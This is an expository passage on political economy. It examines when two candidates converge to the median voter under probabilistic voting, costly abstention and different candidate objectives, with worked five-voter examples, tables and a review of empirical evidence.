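The linear function and the flatter logistic curve barely differ when d is small, because any smooth response function is close to a straight line over a short enough interval. The linear model is therefore a good approximation if positions matter little compared with everything else that affects a vote.

McKelvey and Patty give a reason this might hold in large electorates. In their model, citizens care about policy only to the extent that their own vote might decide the election. That chance shrinks as the electorate grows, and so does the weight of policy in each decision. Across a very large electorate, the small responses that remain still draw the candidates to the position with the highest expected sum of utilities, which is the median under absolute-value utility. But the model also implies that even the most conservative citizens split almost evenly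 between a conservative candidate and a progressive one. Committed partisans do not vote that way, so we also need to consider strongly curved responses.

### The median as a reply to itself

Suppose that all citizens have absolute-value utility with the same a and the same response function F. Suppose also that F is symmetric about zero, meaning F(−d) = 1 − F(d), so that neither candidate has an advantage apart from their position.

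Let the opponent stand at a median, m, while the other candidate stands a distance δ to the right of it. Every citizen at or to the left of m prefers the opponent by exactly aδ, and so votes for the candidate who moved with probability 1 − F(aδ). A citizen to the right of m prefers the candidate who moved by at most aδ, and so votes for that candidate with probability at most F(aδ). If there are L citizens in the first group and R in the second, the candidate who moved expects at most

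L[1 − F(aδ)] + R F(aδ) = n/2 − (L − R)[F(aδ) − 1/2]

votes. By the definition of a median, L is at least as large as R, and symmetry makes F(aδ) at least 1/2. The candidate therefore expects no more than n/2 votes, which is what they would get by staying at m. The same argument applies to moves left, so both candidates at the median is an equilibrium. This holds for every symmetric response function, from an almost flat one to deterministic voting.

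If the number of citizens is odd and F(d) is above 1/2 for every positive d, a candidate who leaves the median loses votes, and the median is the only equilibrium. The candidates divide a fixed number of votes, and each can get half of them by copying the other, so an equilibrium position must get at least half against every opponent. Only the median gets half against an opponent at the median.

In the five-voter electorate, with opinions 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, the median is 0.3 and the mean is 0.44. No voter's opinion lies between the two, so with a = 1, a candidate at the median expects 2 + F(0.14) votes against a candidate at the mean. That is 2.57 votes in the linear model, 2.94 with the steep logistic curve and 3 under deterministic voting.

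Osborne sets a version of this result as an exercise, for candidates who maximise their chance of winning. If the number of citizens is odd and one candidate moves away from the median, more than half of the citizens each vote against that candidate with probability F(aδ), and fewer than half vote for that candidate with a probability as high as that. The opponent at the median therefore wins more often than not.

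Coughlin (1984) looked for conditions of this kind in *Davis-Hinich conditions and median outcomes in probabilistic voting models*. Coughlin started from conditions for deterministic voting and relaxed normality, but kept symmetry and an ideal point for each voter. Coughlin noted that the new conditions are still restrictive and fail in many situations, so median outcomes are unlikely in those situations. *Unidimensional median voter results in probabilistic voting models*, which Coughlin also published in 1984, concerns positions on a single line. The derivation above does not require opinions to be distributed symmetrically, but it is also restrictive because it requires straight-sided utility and the same symmetric response from every voter.

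Symmetry fails, for example, when one candidate is more popular. Suppose a = 1 and the five citizens' biases are uniform between −1.8 and 0.2, where negative numbers favour the first candidate. If both candidates stand at 0.3, the second gets each vote with probability 0.1 and so expects 0.5 votes. If the second candidate moves to 0.8, the probability of getting each vote falls from 0.1 to zero for the three citizens on the left and rises by 0.25 for the two on the right. The expected total rises to 0.7 votes.

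In the linear model, a shared advantage like this left both candidates at the median. Here it does not, because the second candidate has so few votes to lose on the left. A short move from 0.3 to 0.35 would still be a mistake, because it loses 0.025 of a vote from each of three citizens and gains 0.025 from each of two. To benefit, the second candidate has to move far enough that there are no more votes to lose on the left.

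### When the best reply depends on the opponent

Even with a symmetric response, the median is no longer a dominant position once F is curved. The simplest case is the linear function with probabilities cut off at 0 and 1. In the five-voter electorate, this can happen as soon as a exceeds 1.

When a = 2 and the opponent is at 1.0, a candidate at the median, 0.3, is certain of the three votes on the left and gets the vote of the citizen at 0.8 with probability 0.2, for a total of 3.2 expected votes. The candidate can move right without losing any of the three votes until the gap between the candidates falls to 0.5, where the utility difference for those three citizens is exactly 1. At position 0.5, the candidate gets the vote of the citizen at 0.8 with probability 0.4, and the expected total is 3.4. Each step beyond 0.5 loses votes from three citizens and gains them from two, so the best reply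 is 0.5.

A higher a brings the model closer to deterministic voting, as the next table shows for the same opponent.

| Steepness, a | Best reply to an opponent at 1.0 | Expected votes there | Expected votes at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 10 | Anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Deterministic voting | Anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0 | 4 | 3 |

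Both candidates choosing 0.3 remains an equilibrium in every row. As *a* grows without limit, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 for anyone who is not indifferent, and the result becomes the Median Voter Theorem. With absolute-value utility, the equilibrium therefore stays the same all the way from the linear model to deterministic voting.

Smooth curves have the same effect on best replies. With a continuous electorate and a response function that is steepest at zero, such as the logistic, a candidate at the median gains by moving towards an opponent on the right. Citizens between the two candidates are closer to indifference than those on the left, so they respond more to a small move. Di Tella and colleagues found that French candidates shifted towards the opponent they faced in a runoff, which fits a curved response better than a linear one.

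The prediction is less secure without dominance, because a Nash equilibrium requires each candidate to anticipate the other's position correctly. The usual justification is that players learn what to expect by playing the same game many times against different opponents, and Osborne thinks this does not fit many elections well. A dominant position needs no such justification. Under any symmetric response function, though, a candidate at the median still expects at least half the votes whatever the opponent does.

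### Smooth utility and a little noise

The median survives in these examples because utility is an absolute-value function. If utility is instead smooth and strictly concave, and citizens' biases share one distribution, any equilibrium away from the edges of the policy space is at the utilitarian point, however curved the response F is. When both candidates take the same position, every citizen's utility difference between them is zero. Only the slope of F at zero then matters for small moves, so candidates respond to the sum of utilities as they do in the linear model.

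Larger moves can still upset such an equilibrium. In Osborne's example with quadratic utility, the citizens are at −1, −1 and 2, so the median is −1 and the utilitarian point is the mean, 0. Let the biases be uniform between −1 and 1.

If both candidates stand at the median and one moves to −0.9, the two citizens at −1 lose very little utility, so the candidate loses only 0.005 of a vote from each. The citizen at 2 gains 0.59 in utility, which adds 0.295 of a vote.

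If both candidates stand at the mean instead, one of them can move back to −1. This raises the utility of the two citizens there by 1, which is enough to make their votes certain. The candidate is certain to lose the vote of the citizen at 2, but now has two votes instead of an expected 1.5.

When both candidates share any other position, either one also gains by taking a small step towards the mean. Two different positions cannot be an equilibrium either, because both candidates standing at either one of them would then be an equilibrium too. So the example has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

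More noise restores an equilibrium. If candidates maximise their expected votes, both standing at the mean is an equilibrium when the biases range at least from −2 to 2. If they maximise their chance of winning, this equilibrium requires slightly more noise, which agrees with De Donder and Gallego's remark that equilibrium is harder to obtain when candidates care only about winning. If the same three citizens had absolute-value utility, both candidates standing at −1 would be an equilibrium whatever the range of the biases.

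Laussel and Le Breton (2002) prove in *Unidimensional Downsian politics* that, in general, two candidates on a line who maximise their expected margin have no equilibrium in pure strategies when the random part of voting is arbitrarily small but not zero. The result cannot extend to absolute-value utility with a shared symmetric response, because the median is then an equilibrium at every level of noise. Laussel and Le Breton conclude that empirical researchers should measure the strength of partisanship in each group of voters, because the predictions are sensitive to it.

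Duggan shows that an equilibrium exists if each candidate's chance of getting each vote is a concave function of that candidate's position. The linear model meets this condition whenever utility is concave. The logistic model fails it under absolute-value utility, because the logistic curve bends upwards for citizens who prefer the opponent. The median is still an equilibrium in that case, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

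When no pair of fixed positions is stable, candidates can use mixed strategies, choosing positions at random with set probabilities so that the opponent cannot predict them. Duggan reports that this model always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies and that, as the noise goes to zero, the probability that the candidates choose positions close to the median approaches 1. Banks and Duggan present this as an answer to Hinich's charge that the median is an artifact of assuming that voters choose with certainty. According to Duggan, the absence of an equilibrium in fixed positions also contradicts a result Hinich published in 1978.

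Lindbeck and Weibull, however, had concluded in *Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) that no policy near the median is an equilibrium in pure strategies if voters have even the slightest preference between the candidates themselves. They inferred that the Median Voter Theorem "lacks robustness" and probably does not apply to representative democracy.

That conclusion is too strong for candidates who want votes. The lack of a pure equilibrium doesn't mean the median fails, because the mixed equilibria stay close to it when the noise is small. The conclusion also depends on smooth utility. Lindbeck and Weibull's candidates, however, care about policy, which gives them a separate reason to leave the median. A candidate who moves from the median towards a policy they prefer may still win, and if they lose, the opponent carries out the median policy anyway. This reason also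 applies under absolute-value utility.

Absolute-value utility is neither smooth nor strictly concave, and both properties help keep candidates at the median. Because utility has a corner at each citizen's ideal point, the median citizen objects to a small move away from the median as strongly as anyone else. Distant citizens don't respond more strongly than the median citizen, because utility falls in a straight line on either side of the corner.

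The exact result can fail if the corner in the utility function is rounded off. In the five-voter example, consider a rounded utility whose best position in the linear model is 0.311. If both candidates stand at 0.3, a very short move to the right benefits the candidate who makes it, because the median voter hardly reacts and the two voters on the right respond slightly more than the two on the left. If the candidates share any other position and there is very little noise, one of them can return to 0.3 and be almost certain of three votes. So however slight the rounding, no pure equilibrium exists when the noise is small enough. The candidates would still choose positions close to 0.3 most of the time.

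### When the noise is in citizens' opinions

In all these models, candidates know each citizen's opinion and are unsure only about the bias. A model could instead make them unsure about the opinion, by having each citizen vote for the candidate nearest to their usual opinion plus a random error. The error can represent a late change of mind or just the candidates' ignorance of the citizen's opinion.

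Duggan shows that vote-maximising candidates on a line then have a single equilibrium, at the median of the average distribution of noisy opinions. This is the position where the citizens' probabilities of having a noisy opinion to its left add up to n/2. The reasoning is the same as for the Median Voter Theorem. If one candidate stands at this point and the other to its right, everyone whose noisy opinion is left of the midpoint between them votes for the first candidate, and in expectation these citizens are more than half the electorate.

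This kind of noise shifts the candidates' positions even though citizens always vote for the nearer position, however strongly they prefer it. The next table shows the equilibrium for the five voters when every error is normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the error | Equilibrium position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.305 |
| 0.2 | 0.360 |
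| 0.3 | 0.402 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.437 |
| Very large | 0.440 |

When the error is small, the citizens at 0.8 and 1.0 are almost certain to be to the right of any position near 0.3, and how far to the right they are makes no difference. When the error is large, a citizen's probability of being to the left of y falls almost linearly as their opinion moves further to the right of y. The probabilities then add up to n/2 where the total distances to the opinions on each side are equal, which is at the mean. If the errors are uniform and wide enough to reach every opinion from the mean, the equilibrium is exactly at the mean.

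Large errors in opinions therefore pull candidates away from the median, while large biases towards candidates leave them at the median under absolute-value utility. Whether errors or biases make votes unpredictable doesn't affect where candidates stand if opinions are symmetric around a centre, but it does in a skewed electorate.

With small errors, a pure equilibrium always exists here, and it moves smoothly back to the median as the errors disappear. But the median of the noisy opinions is not a dominant position for a candidate who wants votes. Vote shares jump when one candidate crosses the other, as under deterministic voting, so there may be no best reply to an opponent who stands elsewhere. Candidates who care only about winning aim at a different point, which in Osborne's version is the median of the probability distribution of the median opinion.

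### When votes depend on the ratio of utilities

A citizen's bias may also multiply utility instead of adding to it. In the utility-ratio model, utilities are positive, and the citizen votes for the first candidate if the first position's utility is at least b times the second's, where b is a positive random number. In the best-known version, the probability of voting for the first candidate is

u(x, y₁) / [u(x, y₁) + u(x, y₂)].

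If one position is worth 3 to a citizen and the other is worth 1, the citizen votes for the better one with probability 0.75.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between logarithms, so the formula above is also a utility-difference model, with a logistic response (k = 1) to the difference in log utility. In equilibrium, candidates therefore maximise the sum of citizens' log utilities, which is equivalent to maximising the product of their utilities. Duggan calls this position the Nash point, after a measure of social welfare that multiplies utilities together.

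Absolute-value utility is never positive, so we must add a constant c before using it in a ratio, which gives u = c − |y − x|. The constant cancels out in the utility-difference model, but here it can change the best position. With c = 2, the best position for the five voters is still the median, 0.3. With c = 1.1, it is about 0.377, and a candidate there expects 2.508 votes to 2.492 for an opponent at the median. When c is close to 1, the citizen at 1.0 gets so little utility from a position near 0.3 that a small improvement is proportionally large, so that citizen responds more strongly than the others.

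The median result depends on how people compare two positions as well as on how they value each one. In *Expectations about voter choices* (1984), Coughlin compared examples that differed only in how candidates expect a citizen with given utilities to vote. The traditional assumption led to the median, and the ratio assumption to the position with the highest expected log utility.

The difference can be very large when positions concern money. Dolmas (2014), in *Almost orthogonal outcomes under probabilistic voting*, models an economy with four types of people, in which candidates propose taxes on consumption, labour income and capital income. Any revenue left after government spending is returned to everyone in equal payments. The random part of voting has a logistic form in both versions, which differ only in how it combines with utility.

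| Equilibrium policy | Bias added to utility | Bias multiplied by utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on consumption | 0% | 51% |
| Tax on labour income | 25% | 3% |
| Tax on capital income | 0% | 100% |
| Payments to citizens, as a share of output | 0% | 34% |

By Dolmas's measure, these two tax systems are more than four times as far apart as those of the United States and Denmark. Logarithms give more weight to gains for people whose utility is low, so the ratio model favours the poor, who want large payments. The economy is highly simplified, and because it has three taxes, its policies can't be placed on a single line. But Dolmas observes that economists who use probabilistic voting in such models seldom justify their choice between adding and multiplying, and in this example that choice determines whether there is any redistribution.

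## Vote share, winning margin and abstention

The derivation of the median result assumes that each candidate maximises their margin over the opponent. Real candidates might instead want as many votes as possible, or care only about winning. If everyone votes, maximising votes also maximises the margin, because every vote gained is taken from the opponent. The chance of winning is harder to analyse because it depends on both the average vote and how votes vary around it.

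### The chance of winning

Hinich's 1977 paper gives the usual reason for ignoring the difference between maximizing expected vote share and maximizing the chance of winning. Patty (2007), in *Generic difference of expected vote share and probability of victory maximization*, notes that Hinich's argument needs only the central limit theorem. The theorem implies that the total of many independent votes roughly follows a normal distribution. A candidate's chance of winning then depends on how many standard deviations their expected total lies above half the votes. If a change in position raises the expected total and barely changes the standard deviation, it also raises the chance of winning.

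But a move can also change the standard deviation, and a candidate who is ahead may gain by accepting slightly fewer expected votes for a more predictable result. If the citizen at 0.8 in the five-voter electorate moves to 1.0, the opinions are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0. Suppose the opponent stands at 1.0. In the linear model with a = 1 and full turnout, a candidate at the median, 0.3, expects 2.85 votes and wins with probability 0.7056. At 0.2, the candidate expects 2.8 votes but wins with probability 0.7066.

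Patty's general formula explains the example. When a candidate moves slightly, each citizen's voting probability changes a little. The change in the candidate's chance of winning is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the probability that the citizen's vote decides the election. With the candidate at 0.3, each vote on the left is decisive with probability 0.59, and each vote at 1.0 with probability 0.28. A small step left gains support from two citizens, whose probabilities of being decisive add up to 1.18, and loses support from three, whose probabilities add up to 1.16. The median is therefore not a dominant position for a candidate who cares only about winning, though the difference in this example is tiny.

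Patty (2000), in *Plurality and Probability of Victory*, proved that if everyone votes and all citizens look alike to the candidates, a candidate's best reply is always the same whether the aim is to maximize vote share, margin or the chance of winning. Each citizen then votes for a candidate with the same probability, and increasing that probability raises all three. For citizens who differ, the same paper gives a three-voter counterexample to Hinich's claim, in which the best replies still differ when the voters are copied many times.

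Maximizing expected votes and maximizing the chance of winning lead to the same equilibrium more often than they lead to the same best reply. *Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters* (Patty, 1999) considers positions at which every citizen is equally likely to vote for each candidate. All votes are then equally likely to be decisive, so a small move that loses expected votes also lowers the chance of winning. This happens when both candidates stand at the median and neither has an advantage. Duggan (2000) showed that the equilibria also coincide in models that add a private bias to utility, if voters' preferences satisfy a strong form of concavity near the equilibrium. Absolute-value utility does not need such a condition, because with an odd number of citizens, candidates who only want to win are in equilibrium when both stand at the median.

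Maximising vote share and maximising the chance of winning are less likely to lead candidates to the same position if some citizens lean towards a party even when the candidates' positions are identical. Citizens' votes are then not all equally likely to be decisive, so candidates who want to win give some citizens more weight than others. Patty (2007) proves that, for almost all smooth voting probabilities, a position that meets the conditions for maximising vote share fails those for maximising the chance of winning.

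Shared uncertainty can make the two aims lead to the same position again. Suppose a scandal or a good debate adds the same random amount c to every citizen's p. The first candidate's margin is then nc + U(y₁) − U(y₂). In a large electorate the individual biases nearly cancel out, so the first candidate wins if c is greater than −[U(y₁) − U(y₂)]/n. Raising U(y₁) makes this more likely whatever the opponent does. As long as the voting probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the median is again dominant under absolute-value utility.

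### When voting has a cost

If citizens can abstain, a candidate can gain votes without taking any from the opponent, so vote share no longer determines the winning margin. Guy Wolf and Reshef Meir study this case in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model*, where citizens vote for the nearer candidate only if the difference in their distances to the two candidates is at least their private cost of voting, such as the time it takes to get to the polls.

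If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of voting equals the difference in distance, so each citizen's p is the absolute-value utility difference with a = 1. The margin is therefore the same as in the linear model with full turnout, and candidates who maximise it move to the median.

This version also avoids an awkward feature of the linear model, in which a committed partisan sometimes votes for the other side. Here the partisan sometimes abstains instead, and the probabilities reflect only that the candidates don't know each citizen's cost of voting.

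Wolf and Meir prove that the median is the only equilibrium for candidates who maximise their winning margin, under almost any distribution of costs. The argument is the same as for curved response functions, where the median is also a best reply to itself.

The proof assumes that costs do not depend on opinions. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but citizens to the left of 0.5 are half as likely to vote as those to the right for any given difference in distance. Margin maximisers then give citizens on the left half as much weight and go to the weighted median, 0.625.

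### Flank and middle

A candidate who maximises vote share has a reason to leave the median. As fractions of the electorate,

vote share = (turnout + margin)/2.

With full turnout the first term is fixed. With costly voting, turnout rises as the candidates move apart, because citizens have more at stake.

Let the first candidate, at y₁, be on the left, and let this candidate take a small step of length s to the right. Citizens to the left of y₁ form the candidate's flank. The gap between the candidates has shrunk by s, so each of these citizens becomes less likely to vote by s. Citizens between y₁ and the midpoint are now nearer to the first candidate and no nearer to the second, so each becomes more likely to vote by s. Citizens beyond the midpoint never vote for the first candidate. If G(y) is the share of citizens at or to the left of y, then

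change in vote share = s[G(midpoint) − 2G(y₁)].

The candidate stops where the flank contains as many citizens as the stretch between y₁ and the midpoint.

For opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first candidate's condition is 2y₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2, or y₁ = y₂/3. The best position is 0.3 against an opponent at 0.9 and 0.2 against one at 0.6, so no position is dominant. The second candidate's condition is the mirror image, 1 − y₂ = (1 − y₁)/3. Both conditions hold at y₁ = 1/4 and y₂ = 3/4, which is the only equilibrium apart from the same positions with the candidates swapped.

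Each candidate's flank is a quarter of the electorate, and half of it votes, which gives the candidate 12.5 per cent of the electorate. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the probability of voting falls steadily from 0.5 to zero, which adds 6.25 per cent. Each candidate gets 18.75 per cent in total, so turnout is 37.5 per cent.

The next table shows what happens if the first candidate moves while the second stays at 3/4.

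| First candidate's position | First candidate's vote share | Second candidate's vote share | Margin | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.1% | 26.8% | −9.75 points | 43.9% |
| 0.25 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.40 | 17.1% | 11.8% | 5.25 points | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 14.1% | 7.8% | 6.25 points | 21.9% |
| 0.60 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.25 points | 13.9% |

Moving from 1/4 to 1/2 raises the margin from 0 to 0.0625 but cuts the candidate's vote share from 0.1875 to 0.1406. The opponent loses even more votes because fewer of their supporters now think the difference between the candidates is worth voting over.

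In an electorate of a million, the candidate at 1/4 expects 187,500 votes and has an even chance of winning. At 1/2, the same candidate expects 140,625 votes against the opponent's 78,125 and is practically certain to win, so it would be strange for anyone running for a single office to stay at 1/4. Wolf and Meir suggest that the number of votes might matter in its own right where it brings public funding, legitimacy or seats under proportional representation. Where only the winner gets anything, the winning margin describes candidates' incentives better than the number of votes does, and maximizing it leads them back to the median.

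### Candidates who value both

Wolf and Meir also consider candidates who put weight β on the margin and 1 − β on vote share. This amounts to maximising

own vote share − β × opponent's vote share.

When the first candidate steps to the right by s, every citizen beyond the midpoint becomes less likely to vote for the opponent by s. The first candidate values this at βs per citizen, so the condition for the best position becomes

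2G(y₁) = G(midpoint) + β[1 − G(midpoint)].

In a symmetric electorate with candidates equally far from the centre, G(midpoint) = 1/2. The first candidate stands where G(y₁) = (1 + β)/4, and the second where G(y₂) = (3 − β)/4. When β = 0, these positions are the first and third quartiles. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the candidates stand at 0.375 and 0.625 when β = 0.5. They are 0.05 apart when β = 0.9, and they meet at the median only when β = 1.

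These positions are an equilibrium if opinion is not too unevenly distributed. When β = 0, it is enough that the highest density of opinion is at most four times the lowest. In a skewed electorate, the candidates need not stand at quantiles equally far from the median. In one of Wolf and Meir's examples with β = 0, they stand at about the 29th and 79th percentiles. But when costs are evenly spread, every equilibrium leaves exactly (1 − β)/2 of the electorate between the candidates, whatever the distribution of opinion.

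The spread of opinion therefore affects where vote-share maximisers stand, but it does not move candidates at the median. Wolf and Meir compare two symmetric electorates, both with a median of 0.5. The first is densest in the centre, with quartiles at about 0.32 and 0.68, and the second is densest at the two ends, with quartiles at about 0.18 and 0.82. Vote-share maximisers stand nearly twice as far apart in the second electorate.

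Zakharov and Sorokin (2014), in *Policy convergence in a two-candidate probabilistic voting model*, let candidates value the possible voting outcomes in any way. They find that candidates then choose identical positions only if one candidate's gain is always the other's loss, or if the voting probabilities belong to a small special class. The first condition always holds when candidates maximize their winning margins, but when they maximize their vote shares, it holds only if everyone votes.

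### An election in which nobody votes

If both candidates stand at the median, citizens have no reason to prefer either one, and since voting is costly, nobody votes. This is still an equilibrium if candidates maximise their winning margin. When opinions and voting costs are spread evenly, a candidate who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 gets votes from 4.25 per cent of the electorate, but the opponent at 0.5 gets votes from 5.25 per cent. A candidate who maximises vote share would make the same move, because it raises their share of the electorate from zero to 4.25 per cent.

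The prediction of zero turnout is false. The model leaves out people who vote from habit or duty, or because they like a candidate for other reasons. Adding citizens who always vote, and who toss a coin when the candidates are equally near, would not give margin-maximising candidates a reason to leave the median.

John Ledyard's 1984 model of large elections has the same outcome. Its citizens also have private voting costs, but they multiply the difference between the candidates by the chance that their vote will decide the election. Wolf and Meir report that both candidates in the model choose the position that maximises welfare, and that nobody then votes. If welfare is the sum of absolute-value utilities, that position is the median.

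Wolf and Meir's citizens instead act as if their own vote were decisive. Giving them a fixed chance of being decisive would not change the model much, because it has the same effect as dividing each citizen's cost by that chance. The model does not let this chance change with the candidates' positions, for instance because the race becomes closer. Wolf and Meir present Ledyard's result as a contrast to their own, but divergence also requires candidates who value votes for their own sake. Candidates who maximise their margin still converge when they face the same citizens.

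### Responsive voters and low turnout

Low turnout does not necessarily push candidates apart. If half the citizens at every position never vote, each candidate's vote share halves for every pair of candidate positions, so the candidates' best replies are unchanged. Turnout in the earlier equilibrium falls from 37.5 to 18.75 per cent, but the candidates stay at 1/4 and 3/4.

What matters is how strongly turnout responds when citizens have more at stake. Let K(t) be the probability that a citizen votes when one candidate is nearer by t, and let k(t) be the slope of K at t. Opinions are spread evenly, and the candidates stand a distance Δ apart, equally far from the centre. Each flank then contains (1 − Δ)/2 of the electorate. If a candidate moves outwards by a small distance s, each citizen on their flank becomes more likely to vote by k(Δ)s. In the middle, the candidate loses sK(Δ)/2. The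 gain and the loss balance when

k(Δ)/K(Δ) = 1/(1 − Δ).

The left-hand side is the proportional rise in turnout on the flank per unit of extra distance between the candidates. Multiplying K by a constant does not change it, so it does not depend on the general level of turnout. The table compares five voting rules.

| Probability of voting, K(t) | Distance between candidates | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
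| √t | 0.33 | 51.3% |
| t | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| t/2 | 0.50 | 18.75% |
| t² | 0.67 | 24.7% |
| t(2 − t)/2 | 0.42 | 26.9% |

Low turnout does not by itself explain why the candidates are further apart. Turnout falls and the candidates move apart as K(t) goes from √t to t to t², but the other two rows do not fit this pattern. With K(t) = t(2 − t)/2, turnout is lower than with K(t) = t, yet the candidates are closer together. Half the citizens never vote under this rule, and most of the others have low voting costs. Those with low costs vote even when little is at stake, so a candidate gains less by moving towards them.

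Abstention from alienation pushes candidates who maximise vote share further apart. It can also keep even candidates who maximise their winning margin from converging to the median if opinions are sparser at the centre than on either side of it.

### An earlier simulation

Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, had already simulated candidates who maximise their vote share when citizens can abstain or vote for an extreme third party. The electorate has two camps on a line from 0 to 1. A citizen is more likely to vote for a major candidate who is close, to abstain when the two major candidates are about equally far away, and to choose a third party when near either end of the line. The candidates repeatedly take small steps along the line that win them more votes.

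The candidates meet at the median, stop between the median and the centres of the camps, or end up more extreme than the camps, depending on how far apart and how spread out the camps are. These outcomes don't require abstention. In a simplified version, everyone votes for the nearest of the two candidates and two third parties fixed at 0 and 1. The candidates leave the median once opinions are denser at 0.25 and 0.75 than at 0.5. A candidate at the median competes with the third parties for voters near 0.25 and 0.75, so a small step outwards then gains more votes there than it loses in the centre.

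Jones and colleagues also ran the full model on two measured distributions of American opinion. With data from a 2017 political survey, the median is about 0.42 and the simulated candidates settle at about 0.25 and 0.51. With estimates of Twitter users' ideology, the median is about 0.57 and the candidates settle at about 0.20 and 0.65.

These runs use real opinions and simulated candidates. Jones and colleagues chose the strength of abstention and the appeal of third parties to give plausible behaviour, rather than estimating them from votes. Every run included both, so the results do not show how much of the gap comes from abstention. Wolf and Meir's derivation is more informative here, because costly voting is the only departure from full turnout in their basic model.

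### Whether real candidates converge

One way to test for convergence is to compare politicians who represent the same people. *Downs and Two-Party Convergence* (Grofman, 2004) reviews American studies that compare a state's two senators when they belong to different parties, and others that compare a member of Congress with a successor from the other party. Each pair has the same median voter, or nearly the same, so their voting records would be similar if both stood at the median. According to Grofman, the records can differ hugely.

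This is strong evidence that at least one politician in such a pair is away from the median. But it is based on votes in office, which party leaders can influence, and candidates may campaign closer to the centre than they later vote. Different people may also vote in the two elections.

Other researchers have looked for the effect of abstention. Wolf and Meir cite Dreyer and Bauer's study of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016, which found that parties took more extreme positions as their electorates polarised, an effect that faded as turnout rose. Many of these countries use proportional representation, so it is plausible that their parties want votes for their own sake. But most also have more than two large parties. Dreyer and Bauer also measured how many people voted, whereas the candidates' positions in Wolf and Meir's model depend on how strongly turnout responds to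 the choice on offer.

Wolf and Meir also cite calculations by Adams, Merrill and Grofman, who used survey data to estimate who would abstain in the US presidential elections of 1980, 1984, 1988, 1996 and 2000. In all five, the major candidates had an incentive to diverge. Abstention could therefore have separated the candidates, but the calculations don't show whether it did.

Different causes can lead candidates to the same divergent positions, so divergence alone does not show which premise has failed. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Candidates who maximise vote share stand at 1/4 and 3/4 if voting costs are also evenly spread. Grofman describes a model by Anthony McGann in which citizens join the party whose median member is nearer, and each party takes its median member's position. These parties also stand at 1/4 and 3/4, even if everyone votes. In work by Steven Brams,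 two parties can settle at the first and third quartiles, which are again 1/4 and 3/4, to keep a third party from entering between them.

Politicians may also be thinking about elections after the next one. Grofman cites a study of members of the US House of Representatives who later ran for the Senate. They began shifting towards the position of their party's senator 13 years before running, which could move them away from their own district's median even if they had judged its voters perfectly.

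The candidates' positions alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. If candidates stay at 1/4 and 3/4 because voting takes time and effort, turnout should be lowest among citizens midway between them and roughly constant from each candidate's position to the nearer end of the line. If party members keep the candidates apart, the candidates should move when the rules for choosing nominees change. Grofman cites evidence that opening primaries to more voters reduces the differences between the parties, which suggests that nominations are at least part of the cause in the United States.
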